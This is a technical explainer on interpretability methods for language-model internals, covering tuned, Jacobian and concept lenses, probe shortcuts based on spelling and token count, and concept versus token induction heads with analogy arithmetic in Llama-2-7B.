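The tuned lens was an early attempt to correct for changing coordinates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B and was unreliable on BLOOM too. The tuned lens adds a learned matrix W and a learned vector b for each layer ℓ, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out:

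tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U (W_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts W and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's output probabilities. According to *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), this takes about 65 million tokens of text per model, and ready-made lenses exist for Llama-2.

The lens's training goal is wrong for reading the current word. If the model will predict *sank* after *boat*, the lens learns to find signs of *sank* at every layer, and its training doesn't require it to preserve *boat*.

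*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, while the logit lens showed "Mars" before "red", though only in later layers. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and its better predictions came from the constant b, which is the same for every input. Smooth output from a tuned lens in early layers may therefore reveal nothing about the word at that position.

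### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a correction that doesn't involve training on the model's predictions. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change to each number in one vector affects each number in another. They measured how changes at layer ℓ affect the final vectors at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

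Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate idea, the Jacobian lens found that idea more reliably than the other two lenses.

The lens's output was mostly noise in the first third of the network, readable from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and close to the next-token prediction after that. In a 32-layer model, the readable range would run from about layer 12 to layer 29. But the lens uses the unembedding matrix, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes its output as an average over what the model may go on to say. A word can appear in the output because the model has just read it or because the model might use it later.

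One experiment does concern the word at the current position. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country in an ordinary sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

They varied α from 0 to 1 and measured where the resulting vector lay between the vectors for pure B and pure A. In early layers, its position followed α smoothly. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed near one country's vector or the other's and switched sharply between them as α changed. This measurement doesn't use the logit lens, so the sharp switch isn't an artefact of the lens. With an unmixed embedding, however, the country's name appeared in the lens after only a few layers.

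A clear single-token word may therefore be readable in early layers, while the model does not resolve an ambiguous input until the middle layers. This fits the idea that different layers suit different words, though a blend of two embeddings does not occur in ordinary text.

The lens's failure to find a concept in early layers is weak evidence that none is there. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell whether the content is absent or merely unreadable. *U-Space* (2026) describes a later variant, the R-Lens, that limits the build-up of errors in calculating the Jacobian. It reads earlier layers more cleanly, which suggests that the original lens misses something there. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. It is also unclear how well the method works on small models, and a LessWrong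 post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failure on GPT-2.

### Putting multi-token words within reach of a lens

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens is also limited to vocabulary entries, so it shows *phot* when the model is representing "photosynthesis". To address this, Gurnee and colleagues use the template lens, which collects passages that lead up to a chosen word and averages the vectors just before it. This method finds long words about as often as short ones, but it represents a word the model is about to produce rather than one already in the input.

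*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* builds a concept's vector from the model's reading of the word. Its method, the Concept Lens, prompts the model to remember a concept and then gives it an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. It takes the vectors at selected positions in that sentence and subtracts their usual content to get the concept's vector. In a test on five models, 500 single-token words were each split in two, such as *airport* into *air* and *port*. The vector identified the right word among the 500 in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% using the lens's existing vectors for the fragments.

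This test compared each vector with the Jacobian lens's own direction for the word, so a high score shows that the vector identifies "airport", not that it places "airport" near "airfield". Naturally split words can now have a reference vector too, which is useful for studying the disagreement between lenses and Patchscopes. A researcher could measure how closely the residual stream at *astern* matches the vector for "northeastern" at each layer, run Patchscopes on the same occurrences, and compare the two curves without changing the words.

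## How can surface form pass for a concept, and which tests tell them apart?

Most of the scores discussed so far do not show whether a vector places *boat* closer to *ship* than to *coat*, because a probe or similarity measure can do well by relying on a word's spelling, length or tokens. Moving to a later layer does not fix this, since shared wording distorts comparisons at all depths. It is better to choose test words for which similar form and similar meaning would give different results.

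### Five ways to score well without a concept

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to sort nouns into animals and tools. It could score well for at least five reasons unrelated to what animals or tools have in common:

- Words in one class share subwords. If *blackbird* and *hummingbird* both end in the token *bird*, the probe only has to recognise that token.
- Words in one class share endings. Many tools end in *-er*, such as *scraper* and *grinder*, and the vectors may encode this ending even where the tokens differ.
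- The classes differ in word length or in the number of tokens per word.
- The same word occurs in the training and the test data. A probe trained on *hammer* in one sentence may simply recognise *hammer* in another.
- The classes differ in frequency. Probes can predict how common a word is from its vector, so they can use this as a clue to the class. Frequency also affects how well a probe does on each word, and Li and Subramani found this effect to be strongest in Turkish.

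Selectivity guards against memorised words but not against the other four. Random labels are unrelated to length, endings or frequency, so a probe that uses these properties does better on the real labels than on the random ones, which raises its selectivity.

Word endings may explain part of a result by Peng and colleagues, who trained a classifier to separate root words such as *dog* and *progress* from words built on another word, such as *prepared* and *intensive*. It scored above 80% at all layers of six models, compared with about 56% for guessing. They concluded that the vectors preserve information about meaning, but words like *prepared* and *intensive* also have typical suffixes. Such words tend to be longer than roots too, but length is unlikely to explain the result in all six models, because Peng and colleagues could read it clearly from the vectors of only some of them.

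### A probe that only counts tokens

Suppose a researcher collects 100 animal words and 100 tool words, and the tokenizer happens to split far more of the tool words into multiple tokens.

| | One token | Several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 90 | 10 |
| Tools | 20 | 80 |

A probe that labels every single-token word "animal" and every other word "tool" gets 90 animals and 80 tools right, which is 85% of the list. It would label *hammer* an animal and *armadillo* a tool.

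The probe could read a word's token count from its vector even at the embedding layer. Many tokenizers put a space at the start of a word's first token, so the last piece of a split word lacks one. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) sorts the embeddings of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, into 200 clusters, 59 of which contain only word parts and special symbols. Whole words and word parts therefore lie largely in different regions of that embedding table.

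To expose the shortcut, the researcher can keep 20 single-token words and 10 longer ones from each class. The token-counting rule now gets 20 animals and 10 tools right, or 30 of the 60 words, which is chance. A probe that still scores 85% on this list must be using something other than token count.

### Sentences that share words but not meaning

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) contrasts form with meaning using groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses the original's words but changes its meaning. For the original "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor replaces "inside" with "outside".

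A layer succeeds on a group if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

success rate = share of groups in which d(original, paraphrase) < min(d(original, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor))

Here d is the distance between two sentence vectors, each scaled to length 1, so it ranks pairs in the same order as cosine similarity. If the three distances were in random order, a third of the groups would succeed.

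Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the Gemma-based KaLM, which are trained to give similar texts similar vectors. They used 4,752 groups of image captions from the SugarCrepe++ dataset and 125,000 comparisons built from 5,000 factual prompts in the CounterFact dataset. For each sentence, they tried both the average of all token vectors and the last token's vector.

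Shared words caused errors at all depths. With averaged vectors, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Only later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even there errors on the captions remained frequent. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor is about a different person or place. But they did poorly on captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation, such as open instead of closed pizza boxes.

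Wording also affects what a model writes. In another experiment, Rizwan and colleagues edited 2,000 facts stored in Llama-3-8B and then prompted it for unrelated facts. The most likely next token changed for 57% of prompts worded like the edited fact and 49% of prompts worded differently.

### Why less token identity doesn't mean more meaning

At each layer, Rizwan and colleagues also trained a probe to name the token at each position. It transforms the vector h and compares the result with every entry e(v) in the model's input embedding table:

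z = W h + b

score of token v = cosine similarity of z and e(v)

All tokens at a layer share one W and b. Feucht and colleagues' probes learned a separate direction for each vocabulary entry, so the shared design should work better for tokens that are rare in the training text.

Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around mid-depth, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. To measure meaning, Rizwan and colleagues tested each layer's sentence vectors on tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, dipped or stalled in the same middle region, and recovered later. Reranking scores stayed flat and clustering scores mostly improved with depth, with no dip in the middle. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the last.

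A low score for token identity can't stand in for a test of meaning. In these models, the layers with the least readable tokens are often among the weaker ones for meaning, and they are also where shared words most often caused errors in the sentence comparison. Choosing the layer with the lowest token identity score could therefore mean choosing a poor one.

The early drop that Feucht and colleagues found is separate from the dip in Rizwan and colleagues' probe results, because the drop occurs only at the end of multi-token words and names. Rizwan and colleagues' probe covers every token in ordinary text, and the dip lies about 40% to 60% of the way through the model's layers.

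Rizwan and colleagues' results also complicate Skean and colleagues' explanation that middle layers do well because they compress a text. Rizwan and colleagues found the strongest compression in the same layers as the dip, and better vectors only in later layers. Compression can't fully explain the dip, since they report a similar one in a model whose entropy stays roughly constant. The two studies used different models and sets of tasks, which may account for part of the disagreement.

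### How much carries over from sentences to words

Part of the sentence result comes from averaging. In Llama and Gemma, the vectors for "A motorcycle is parked" are the same whether "inside" or "outside" follows, so half of the eight words contribute identical vectors to both averages. This explains why overlap can mislead at any depth, but not why it misleads most in the middle.

A single-token word has nothing to average. *Boat* and *coat* share letters but no token, so any similarity due to spelling must come from what the model has learned about those two tokens. The sentence result applies more directly to multi-token words when a researcher averages their token vectors. In *fo|lder* and *fo|od*, the vector at *fo* makes up half of each average, and it is the same at every layer when the preceding text is the same. Reading only the last token's vector avoids this problem for words that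 begin with the same token, but words that end with the same token, such as *po|or* and *err|or*, still start from the same embedding at that position.

Rizwan and colleagues ran one test on words, using SemCor, a collection of texts annotated with the sense of each word. A linear probe chose among the 1,000 most frequent senses from the vectors of Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy again dipped in the middle layers and partly recovered, but the later layers did no better than the early ones. The test doesn't separate form from meaning, because most senses belong to only one word or a few. A probe that recognises the word "bank" can rule out nearly all the wrong senses, so its accuracy can dip simply because words become harder to recognise.

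Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used the same collection for a test that does separate them. They compared pairs of sentences in which the target words were the same or different and had the same or a different sense. "Bank" for money and "bank" of a river share only their form, while two synonyms share only their meaning. From the average similarities, they calculated how much more a shared form contributes than a shared meaning:

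R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

R is positive if sharing a form makes vectors more similar than sharing a meaning does, and negative if meaning counts for more. These are their values for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers:

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

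Form outweighed meaning at every layer of this model and on average in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-2-13B, the influence of form falls until a quarter of the way through the layers, rises around the middle, and then falls again. The rise is in the same region as the dip in the sentence tests, which suggests that averaging over sentences isn't the only cause of the dip.

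Ait Hou and Hwa measured activity inside the feed-forward blocks, so the values may differ in the residual stream. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, which lowers their similarity and raises R. Word frequency explains little of R, as the correlation between them was 0.15.

### The embedding layer as a baseline

If a probe separates animals from tools with 85% accuracy at the embedding and 87% at layer 10, the layers have added at most two percentage points. Every layer sweep therefore needs the embedding accuracy as a baseline, because without it a reader might credit layer 10 with all 87%.

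But a high embedding baseline doesn't prove that the probe relies on surface form, because training also puts information about meaning into the input embeddings. Grindrod and Grindrod inspected their 200 clusters of these embeddings by hand and list 67 that group words by meaning, including clusters of family members, body parts, clothing and countries. Subtracting the embedding score would therefore discount real semantic information along with the shortcuts.

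The same clusters also show the influence of form. Lowercase "chocolate" and capitalised "Chocolate" fall in different clusters, each with colours and flavours. First names such as John and Michael form two clusters, one for tokens that include a preceding space and one for tokens that don't. Other clusters group words by the endings *-ing*, *-ed* or *-ly*. The evidence for grouping by meaning is mainly the researchers' own judgement, although they also tested whether the clusters reflect human ratings of words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness.

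For a multi-token word, the baseline has the opposite weakness. At the last subword of "northeastern", the embedding represents only *astern*, so almost any later layer will beat it, and the gain may come from combining the subwords rather than from representing the word's meaning. Some last subwords do hint at the kind of thing a word names. One of Grindrod and Grindrod's clusters contains *ville*, *ford* and *ley*, all common place-name endings, so a probe for places could do fairly well without the rest of the name.

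For a multi-token word, the average embedding of all its tokens is a fairer baseline, because it includes every piece of the word but no processing by the layers. A second useful baseline is a probe given only the word's length, token count, frequency and last letters. If it scores as well as the probe trained on the model's vectors, the latter's score is not evidence of a concept.

The baseline also limits what Ait Hou and Hwa can conclude. For Llama-2-13B, they found R to be 0.82 for the embeddings and 0.91 at layer 0, and infer that the network doesn't simply inherit the influence of form from its input. But R is at most 0.48 at every later layer in the table. The first layer may add to the influence of form, but the rest of the network reduces it well below the level of the embeddings.

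### Synonyms and translations against look-alikes

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) built 150 items, each with a word, a synonym and a look-alike, such as *torch*, *flashlight* and *touch*. They mainly studied image models but also tested three Qwen3 text-embedding models. The table gives the number of items in which the synonym was closer to the word than the look-alike was.

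| Competitor of the synonym | Items | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word one letter away (*torch*, *touch*) | 150 | 119 | 118 | 124 | 75 |
| An antonym (*brave*, *cowardly*) | 50 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 25 |
| A base word (*disappear*, *appear*) | 35 | 22 | 20 | 26 | 17.5 |

The synonym was closer to the target than a word one letter away about 80% of the time. Spelling still had an effect, since the similarity between the target and these look-alikes was more than two standard deviations above that of an average pair of words. The synonym did much worse against base words, such as *appear* for *disappear*, and in the two smaller models the result was close to chance. But *appear* is related to *disappear* in meaning as well as form, and the list includes odd pairs such as *injury* and *jury*.

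Differences in word frequency may also have made some of the synonym's wins easy. In the typical item with a one-letter look-alike, the most common word was about six times as frequent as the rarest, and a few of the look-alikes were strings such as *icc*. The test used only the final output of models trained for similarity, so it doesn't show which layer of an ordinary language model would pass.

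A layer fails this test if look-alikes are closer than synonyms in at least half of the items. The vectors need centring first, because otherwise a failure may come from their overall geometry. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, synonyms, antonyms and random pairs had nearly the same cosine similarity, although probes could still tell the relations apart. If all pairs are about equally similar, the comparison gives no evidence for or against a concept.

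Names provide a similar test in Llama-2-7B itself. For *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) collected different names for the same entity, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for one rugby team. They showed the model each sentence twice, read the vector at the last token of the name in the second copy, and scored how well the vectors clustered by entity. For varied names, the score rose from 0.30 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8 and was lower at layers 16 and 32. Static word vectors, which ignore context, scored clearly worse than the best layer.

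The model still scored poorly when an entity's names were very different, with only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Shared topics could have raised the scores, since sentences about the same team are often on the same subject. So could the method Sakata and colleagues first used to reduce each vector to 20 numbers, which finds directions that separate the labelled entities. The layer 8 result is therefore good evidence that different names for the same entity get similar vectors, but weaker evidence that the name alone is responsible.

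Translations can remove shared spelling. The Russian word for a small boat, *лодка*, has no letters in common with *boat* as a computer encodes them. The fairest comparison is with other Russian nouns, because all Russian words may differ from English ones in the same way. If *лодка* is no closer to *boat* at a given layer than an unrelated Russian noun of similar frequency, that counts against a shared concept there.

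### The same word split differently

A word's concept should stay the same when the word is split into different tokens, so the vectors for "table" and *ta|ble* should be much closer to each other than to the vector of another word with the same last token. If the vector for *ta|ble* is closer to those of other words ending in *ble* than to that of "table", it still depends mostly on the word's tokens.

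Peng and colleagues gave Llama 3 the two pieces of a word together instead of separately. In the middle layers, the sum of the pieces' vectors often matched the whole word's vector after one rotation fitted to all words. *TokDrift* (2025) describes a related comparison of computer code before and after rewriting that changed its tokens. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions' vectors were mostly closest in the middle layers and less similar at the last layer.

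One test checks whether the vector of a split word, such as *ta|ble*, is close to the vector of the single token "table". A vector that represents the concept should pass, but one that represents only the spelling could pass too, because both forms are spelled the same. A stricter test checks whether the vector of *bo|at* is closer to that of *ship*, which has a similar meaning, than to that of *coat*, which has a similar spelling. For words without a single-token form, such as "northeastern", a researcher can compare the vectors of two different splits.

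### Nonwords made from real pieces

Shuffled nonwords like those of Kaplan and colleagues can also test whether a probe reads meaning. The researcher swaps the first tokens among multi-token animal names and keeps the last tokens in place. If the probe labels the resulting nonwords as animals about as often and as confidently as the real names, it is relying on the individual tokens.

The real names and nonwords must have the same number of tokens. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) points out that tokenizers typically split invented words into several fragments, so a comparison with common single-token words would mostly measure token count. Matching the number of letters isn't enough. *SubTokenTest* (2026) describes a control that replaces each word with random letters of the same length. This suits its purpose of finding where a model encodes letter counts, but random letters probably split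 into more tokens than a real word.

A weak effect on nonwords does not discredit a probe. *Pseudowords as probes* cites evidence that people also respond to hints of meaning in invented words, and a nonword ending in *bird* suggests an animal. The important comparison is between the probe's performance on the real names and on the nonwords.

### Matching the classes

Matching token counts, as in the invented example, removes one shortcut but leaves spelling, length and frequency. Gjølbye and colleagues controlled for spelling using 384 nouns from six categories, including animals, plants and food. They sorted the words into four groups by their letter sequences, with 16 words from each category in every group, so a word's spelling group gave no information about its category. They also compared the results with those from category labels shuffled among words of similar length.

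Even this didn't remove every trace of form. An untrained network with random weights still placed nouns of the same category together slightly more often than expected from shuffled labels (18.3% of nearest neighbours, compared with 16.4% by chance). The difference was statistically significant for nouns and for a separate list of brand names. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore judged the trained image models against the untrained network instead of against chance.

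If matching the classes on surface form lowers a probe's score to that of a surface-only probe, this is evidence against the probe having read a concept. A smaller drop is harder to interpret because matching often leaves fewer and less typical words. Training the probe on single-token words and testing it on multi-token words helps in such cases, because token count can't distinguish the classes within either set. A probe that fails this test may still have read a concept, since the model may represent the same concept somewhat differently in words it assembles from several tokens.

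### Holding out whole word families

A strict split between training and test data keeps every form, derivative and compound of a word on the same side, so that *horse*, *horses* and *seahorse* stay together. For multi-token words, it should also keep words with the same last token together. Using different sentences in each set doesn't separate concept from surface form if both sets contain *hammer*, and putting *hammer* in one and *hammers* in the other is hardly better.

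Gjølbye and colleagues split their nouns in half, averaged the vectors for each category in one half, and assigned each word in the other half to the category with the closest average. This method put 91% to 93% of the unseen nouns in the right category for the three Qwen3 models, compared with 18% for the network with random weights and 17% by chance. Memorised words can't explain the Qwen3 results, and the balanced spelling groups make shared letter sequences an unlikely explanation.

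If a probe is accurate on new sentences with familiar words but no more accurate than a surface-only baseline on new word families, it has learned a list of words. If it stays accurate on the new families, the vectors encode something that members of a class share, but this may be as broad as "animal" and may not distinguish a horse from a donkey.

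## Can meaning and spelling be separated within one layer?

Form affects similarity at every depth, so moving to another layer won't remove its effect. An alternative is to extract only the part of one layer's vector that carries meaning. In Llama-2-7B, this raised accuracy on analogies about capital cities from 47% to 80%. The method uses the weights of attention heads that copy words, so it needs no probe trained on labelled examples.

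### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

A model can predict repeated text with induction heads, which are attention heads that copy from earlier in the text. Suppose "waxwing" consists of the tokens *w*, *ax* and *wing* and has already appeared once. When *w* appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first *w* and makes *ax* more likely. This mechanism copies one token at a time, so it explains translation poorly, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens.

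Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They call these concept induction heads, and the familiar kind token induction heads. To find them, they used activation patching:

1. The first prompt contains some random tokens followed by a name, then the same random tokens again and the name's first token. With "waxwing" as the name, it ends in *w*.
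2. The second prompt is the same except that other random tokens replace the first half, so there is nothing to copy.
3. They take one head's output at the last random token before the final *w* in the first prompt and put it in the same place in the second.
4. They measure how much more likely *ax* becomes after *w*.

A head that copies only the next token would promote *w* at the patched position, but has no obvious way to promote *ax*. A head that carries the whole word could do so. The concept copying score averages the effect over 1,024 names from the CounterFact dataset:

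concept copying score = average of [P(second token, with the patch) − P(second token, without it)]

To compute the token copying score, Feucht, Todd and colleagues replaced the name with random tokens and measured how much the probability of the next token rose. As a check, they also measured whether heads promote random tokens two steps ahead. The strongest of these effects were at least three times smaller than those for names, so the concept heads don't simply copy lists of tokens.

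Single heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B, head 1 of layer 14, raises the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points, about ten times as much as the next head. The order of the remaining heads therefore depends on very small differences, and experiments that change many heads together give stronger evidence.

Concept heads are concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and occur more often in late layers. Token heads tend to attend to the next token to be copied, and concept heads to the last token of the upcoming name. So the model itself reads a word from its last subword position, after the early layers have assembled it there.

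Token heads and concept heads are also found in nearby layers. One of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7B is in layer 11, near the top concept head, so the model uses both kinds of information in the middle of the network.

### What the model loses without each kind of head

To find out what the heads do, Feucht, Todd and colleagues gave models a list of ten words and the first nine answers, and had them supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the answers were English translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In the nonsense task, the items to copy were random tokens. They then disabled the top heads of one kind by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 ordinary documents.

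| Task in Llama-2-7B | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls sharply | little change |
| Copying nonsense | little change | accuracy falls sharply |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

The first two rows show a double dissociation, in which each kind of damage destroys performance on one task but not the other. This rules out the explanation that one task is harder and therefore impaired by any damage. The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it can copy "windowpane" either as a word or token by token.

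The models' mistakes also suggest that meaning and spelling can be separated. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B could no longer repeat a long sentence exactly but paraphrased it, for example writing "many times" for "in many cases". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact line of code that does the same thing.

How well meaning and spelling separate varies by word and by model. For single-token French words, disabling the concept heads harmed translation less, and Feucht, Todd and colleagues suggest that token heads can help with meaning when a word is one token. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling the concept heads also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling the token heads also harmed performance on translation and synonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other three models on at least 2 trillion, so the two roles may separate only with more training.

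Feucht, Todd and colleagues also tested whether concept heads carry meaning independently of language. They recorded the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model wrote "child" in Chinese. Feucht (2026) reports in the talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* that this worked almost 40% of the time, close to the model's ordinary accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese. The Italian spelling can't explain the result, because the model never wrote the Italian word.

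### Turning the heads into a lens

An attention head transforms each vector it draws on with two learned matrices. In Llama-2-7B, the value matrix V compresses the vector from 4,096 numbers to 128, and the output matrix O expands the result back to 4,096. Their product, OV, can be applied to any vector h, and OVh is what the head would output if it attended only to that vector's position.

Adding up the products for the top 80 concept heads gives the concept lens:

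L = sum of O(l,h) V(l,h) over the top 80 concept heads

Here l is the layer and h is the head number. The token lens is built in the same way from the top 80 token heads. The number 80 comes from the translation experiment, where it worked best, so it was not tuned on analogies.

The concept lens takes a vector and produces another, which the logit lens can turn into tokens to show what the concept lens extracts. The project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* uses the example "cardinals", which is split into *card* and *inals*. Applying both lenses to the vector at *inals* gives tokens related to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. As in the word-sense sweeps, the difference must come from context, but it could reflect the prompt's topic rather than the word's sense.

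### Athens − Greece + China, step by step

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the lenses on a well-known property of older word vectors. In word2vec, a method from 2013, subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector close to *queen*. If two pairs of words differ in the same way, their four vectors form a parallelogram. For capitals, the test runs as follows:

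1. Give the model "She travelled to Athens", and do the same with Greece, China, Beijing and every other country and capital in the list. The fixed opening makes clear that each word is a place.
2. At one layer, record the vector at the last token of each place name, such as *ens* in "Athens".
3. Multiply every vector by the concept lens L.
4. Calculate L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China.
5. Find the word in the list whose transformed vector is closest to the result. The answer counts as correct only if this is Beijing.

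A hypothetical vector of three numbers illustrates why step 3 might matter. The first number identifies the country (0 for Greece, 2 for China), the second is 1 for a capital and 0 for a country, and the third is the position of the word's first letter in the alphabet.

| Word | Country | Capital? | First letter | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10.2 |
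| China | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Beijing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The first two numbers match Beijing exactly. The third number, which represents spelling, doesn't fit the parallelogram, and this error puts the result closer to Athens than to Beijing. Without the third number, the distance to Beijing is 0 and the answer is correct, so the information about capitals was complete and the spelling interfered with the comparison.

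The same reasoning applies to real vectors, even though they don't store spelling in a single number. The error in the raw arithmetic is Athens − Greece + China − Beijing, and the lens multiplies it by L. The lens helps if it shrinks this error more than it shrinks the distances between the candidate words.

### Which lens helps with which task

For capitals, the concept lens reached 80%, compared with 47% for the raw vectors. It did as well as Llama-2-7B does with five examples in its prompt. It also helped with family words, such as *uncle* and *aunt*.

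The token lens worked better for changes in how a word is written. On analogies such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*, the project page for *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* gives about 80% with the token lens and about 30% with raw vectors. This reversal shows that the concept lens isn't just a general way of cleaning up vectors. Results for the *-s* ending fit the same pattern. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, where *cows* differs from *cow* in meaning as well as spelling, but only the token lens worked for verbs such as *searches*, where the ending mostly marks agreement with the subject.

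As a baseline, Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up the OV matrices of all the heads in the model. If attention heads in general ignored irrelevant parts of the vector, this sum should have worked as well as the chosen heads. The chosen heads did better on most of the 14 word2vec tasks, but not on adverbs (*amazingly*), comparatives (*bigger*) or superlatives (*greatest*).

Many tests of word analogies exclude the three input words from the possible answers. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, cite evidence that the classic successes often depend on this exclusion, because the closest word tends to be one of the inputs. Feucht, Wallace and Bau report that wrong answers were often one of the input words, so they evidently left the inputs in, which makes their test harder. Their test is easier in another way, because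 the only candidates were the words in the task. Beijing had to be a closer match than other capitals and countries, but not the rest of the vocabulary.

Accuracy on currencies was also much lower without an opening phrase. This may be because words such as "real" aren't recognisable as money on their own, so there is no currency sense for the lens to extract.

### Is there a separate space for meaning?

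The concept lens makes some directions in the vector stronger and others weaker without removing any, so it doesn't isolate meaning by keeping one set of directions and deleting the rest. One head's matrix can cover at most 128 directions, but 80 heads can cover up to 10,240, more than the 4,096 that exist. Feucht, Wallace and Bau found that both lenses do cover all 4,096.

Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. They then set all but the largest singular values to zero and repeated the arithmetic at the best layer for each task. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total. They conclude that the lens in effect projects the vectors onto a smaller space.

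Feucht is more cautious in the talk, noting that removing the weak directions didn't improve accuracy either. If those directions still carried much information about spelling, removing them should have improved it. The lens has probably already made them too weak to matter. The result means that 256 numbers per word are enough for these tasks when using the lens, but the other directions of the original vector may still contain meaning.

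### Interference or absence?

Feucht, Wallace and Bau ran the arithmetic at each layer, and the raw vectors reached no more than about 50% on capitals even at the best layer. The lens uses the same vectors and no further information about the words, so a poor raw score at a layer can come from interference and is weak evidence that the layer lacks the concept. A layer sweep on raw vectors alone might therefore have led a reader to underestimate how well Llama-2-7B represents the relation between countries and capitals.

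However, the lens could have supplied some of the structure. Suppose the vectors for a few dozen places only identified each place, with no common direction from country to capital. Some matrix could still map them to perfect parallelograms as long as none of them was a weighted sum of the others, and even 256 directions would be enough for this. The weights of the concept heads come from training on a vast amount of text, so they could contain part of the model's information about capitals.

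This is less likely to be the whole explanation because nobody fitted the lens to analogies, and because the sum of all heads, which comes from the same training, did worse on capitals. Another test would be to apply the lens to the input embeddings of single-token places. If it did equally well there, the structure would come from the embeddings or the lens, and the layers would have contributed little.

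Using the lens still requires choosing a layer, and Feucht, Wallace and Bau picked the best one for each task. To build the lens, they combined heads from different layers and applied them all to a vector from one layer. They justify this by its success and by evidence that the middle layers represent information in similar ways. At a very early or late layer, the vectors may no longer suit these heads, so a low score there could reflect this mismatch rather than a missing concept.

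### Newer models

Feucht, Todd and colleagues found both kinds of head in four models, but they tested the arithmetic with lenses only on Llama-2-7B. There is also evidence about raw vectors in newer models. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues collected human ratings of 4,048 analogies and tested whether people preferred those whose vectors were closer to a parallelogram. They measured this closeness for an analogy "A is to B as C is to D" by the cosine similarity between B − A and D − C. The table gives the standardised coefficient relating this similarity to the ratings, where 0 means no relation. GloVe is an older set of word vectors, built from counts of which words occur together.

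| Source of the vectors | Relation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.033 |

The language models' vectors came from the residual stream at every fourth layer, with each word given to the model alone. Vectors taken from within the full analogy did even worse. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of parallelograms inside these models, although the models' own answers to analogies fit the parallelogram pattern well when the words are represented by GloVe vectors.

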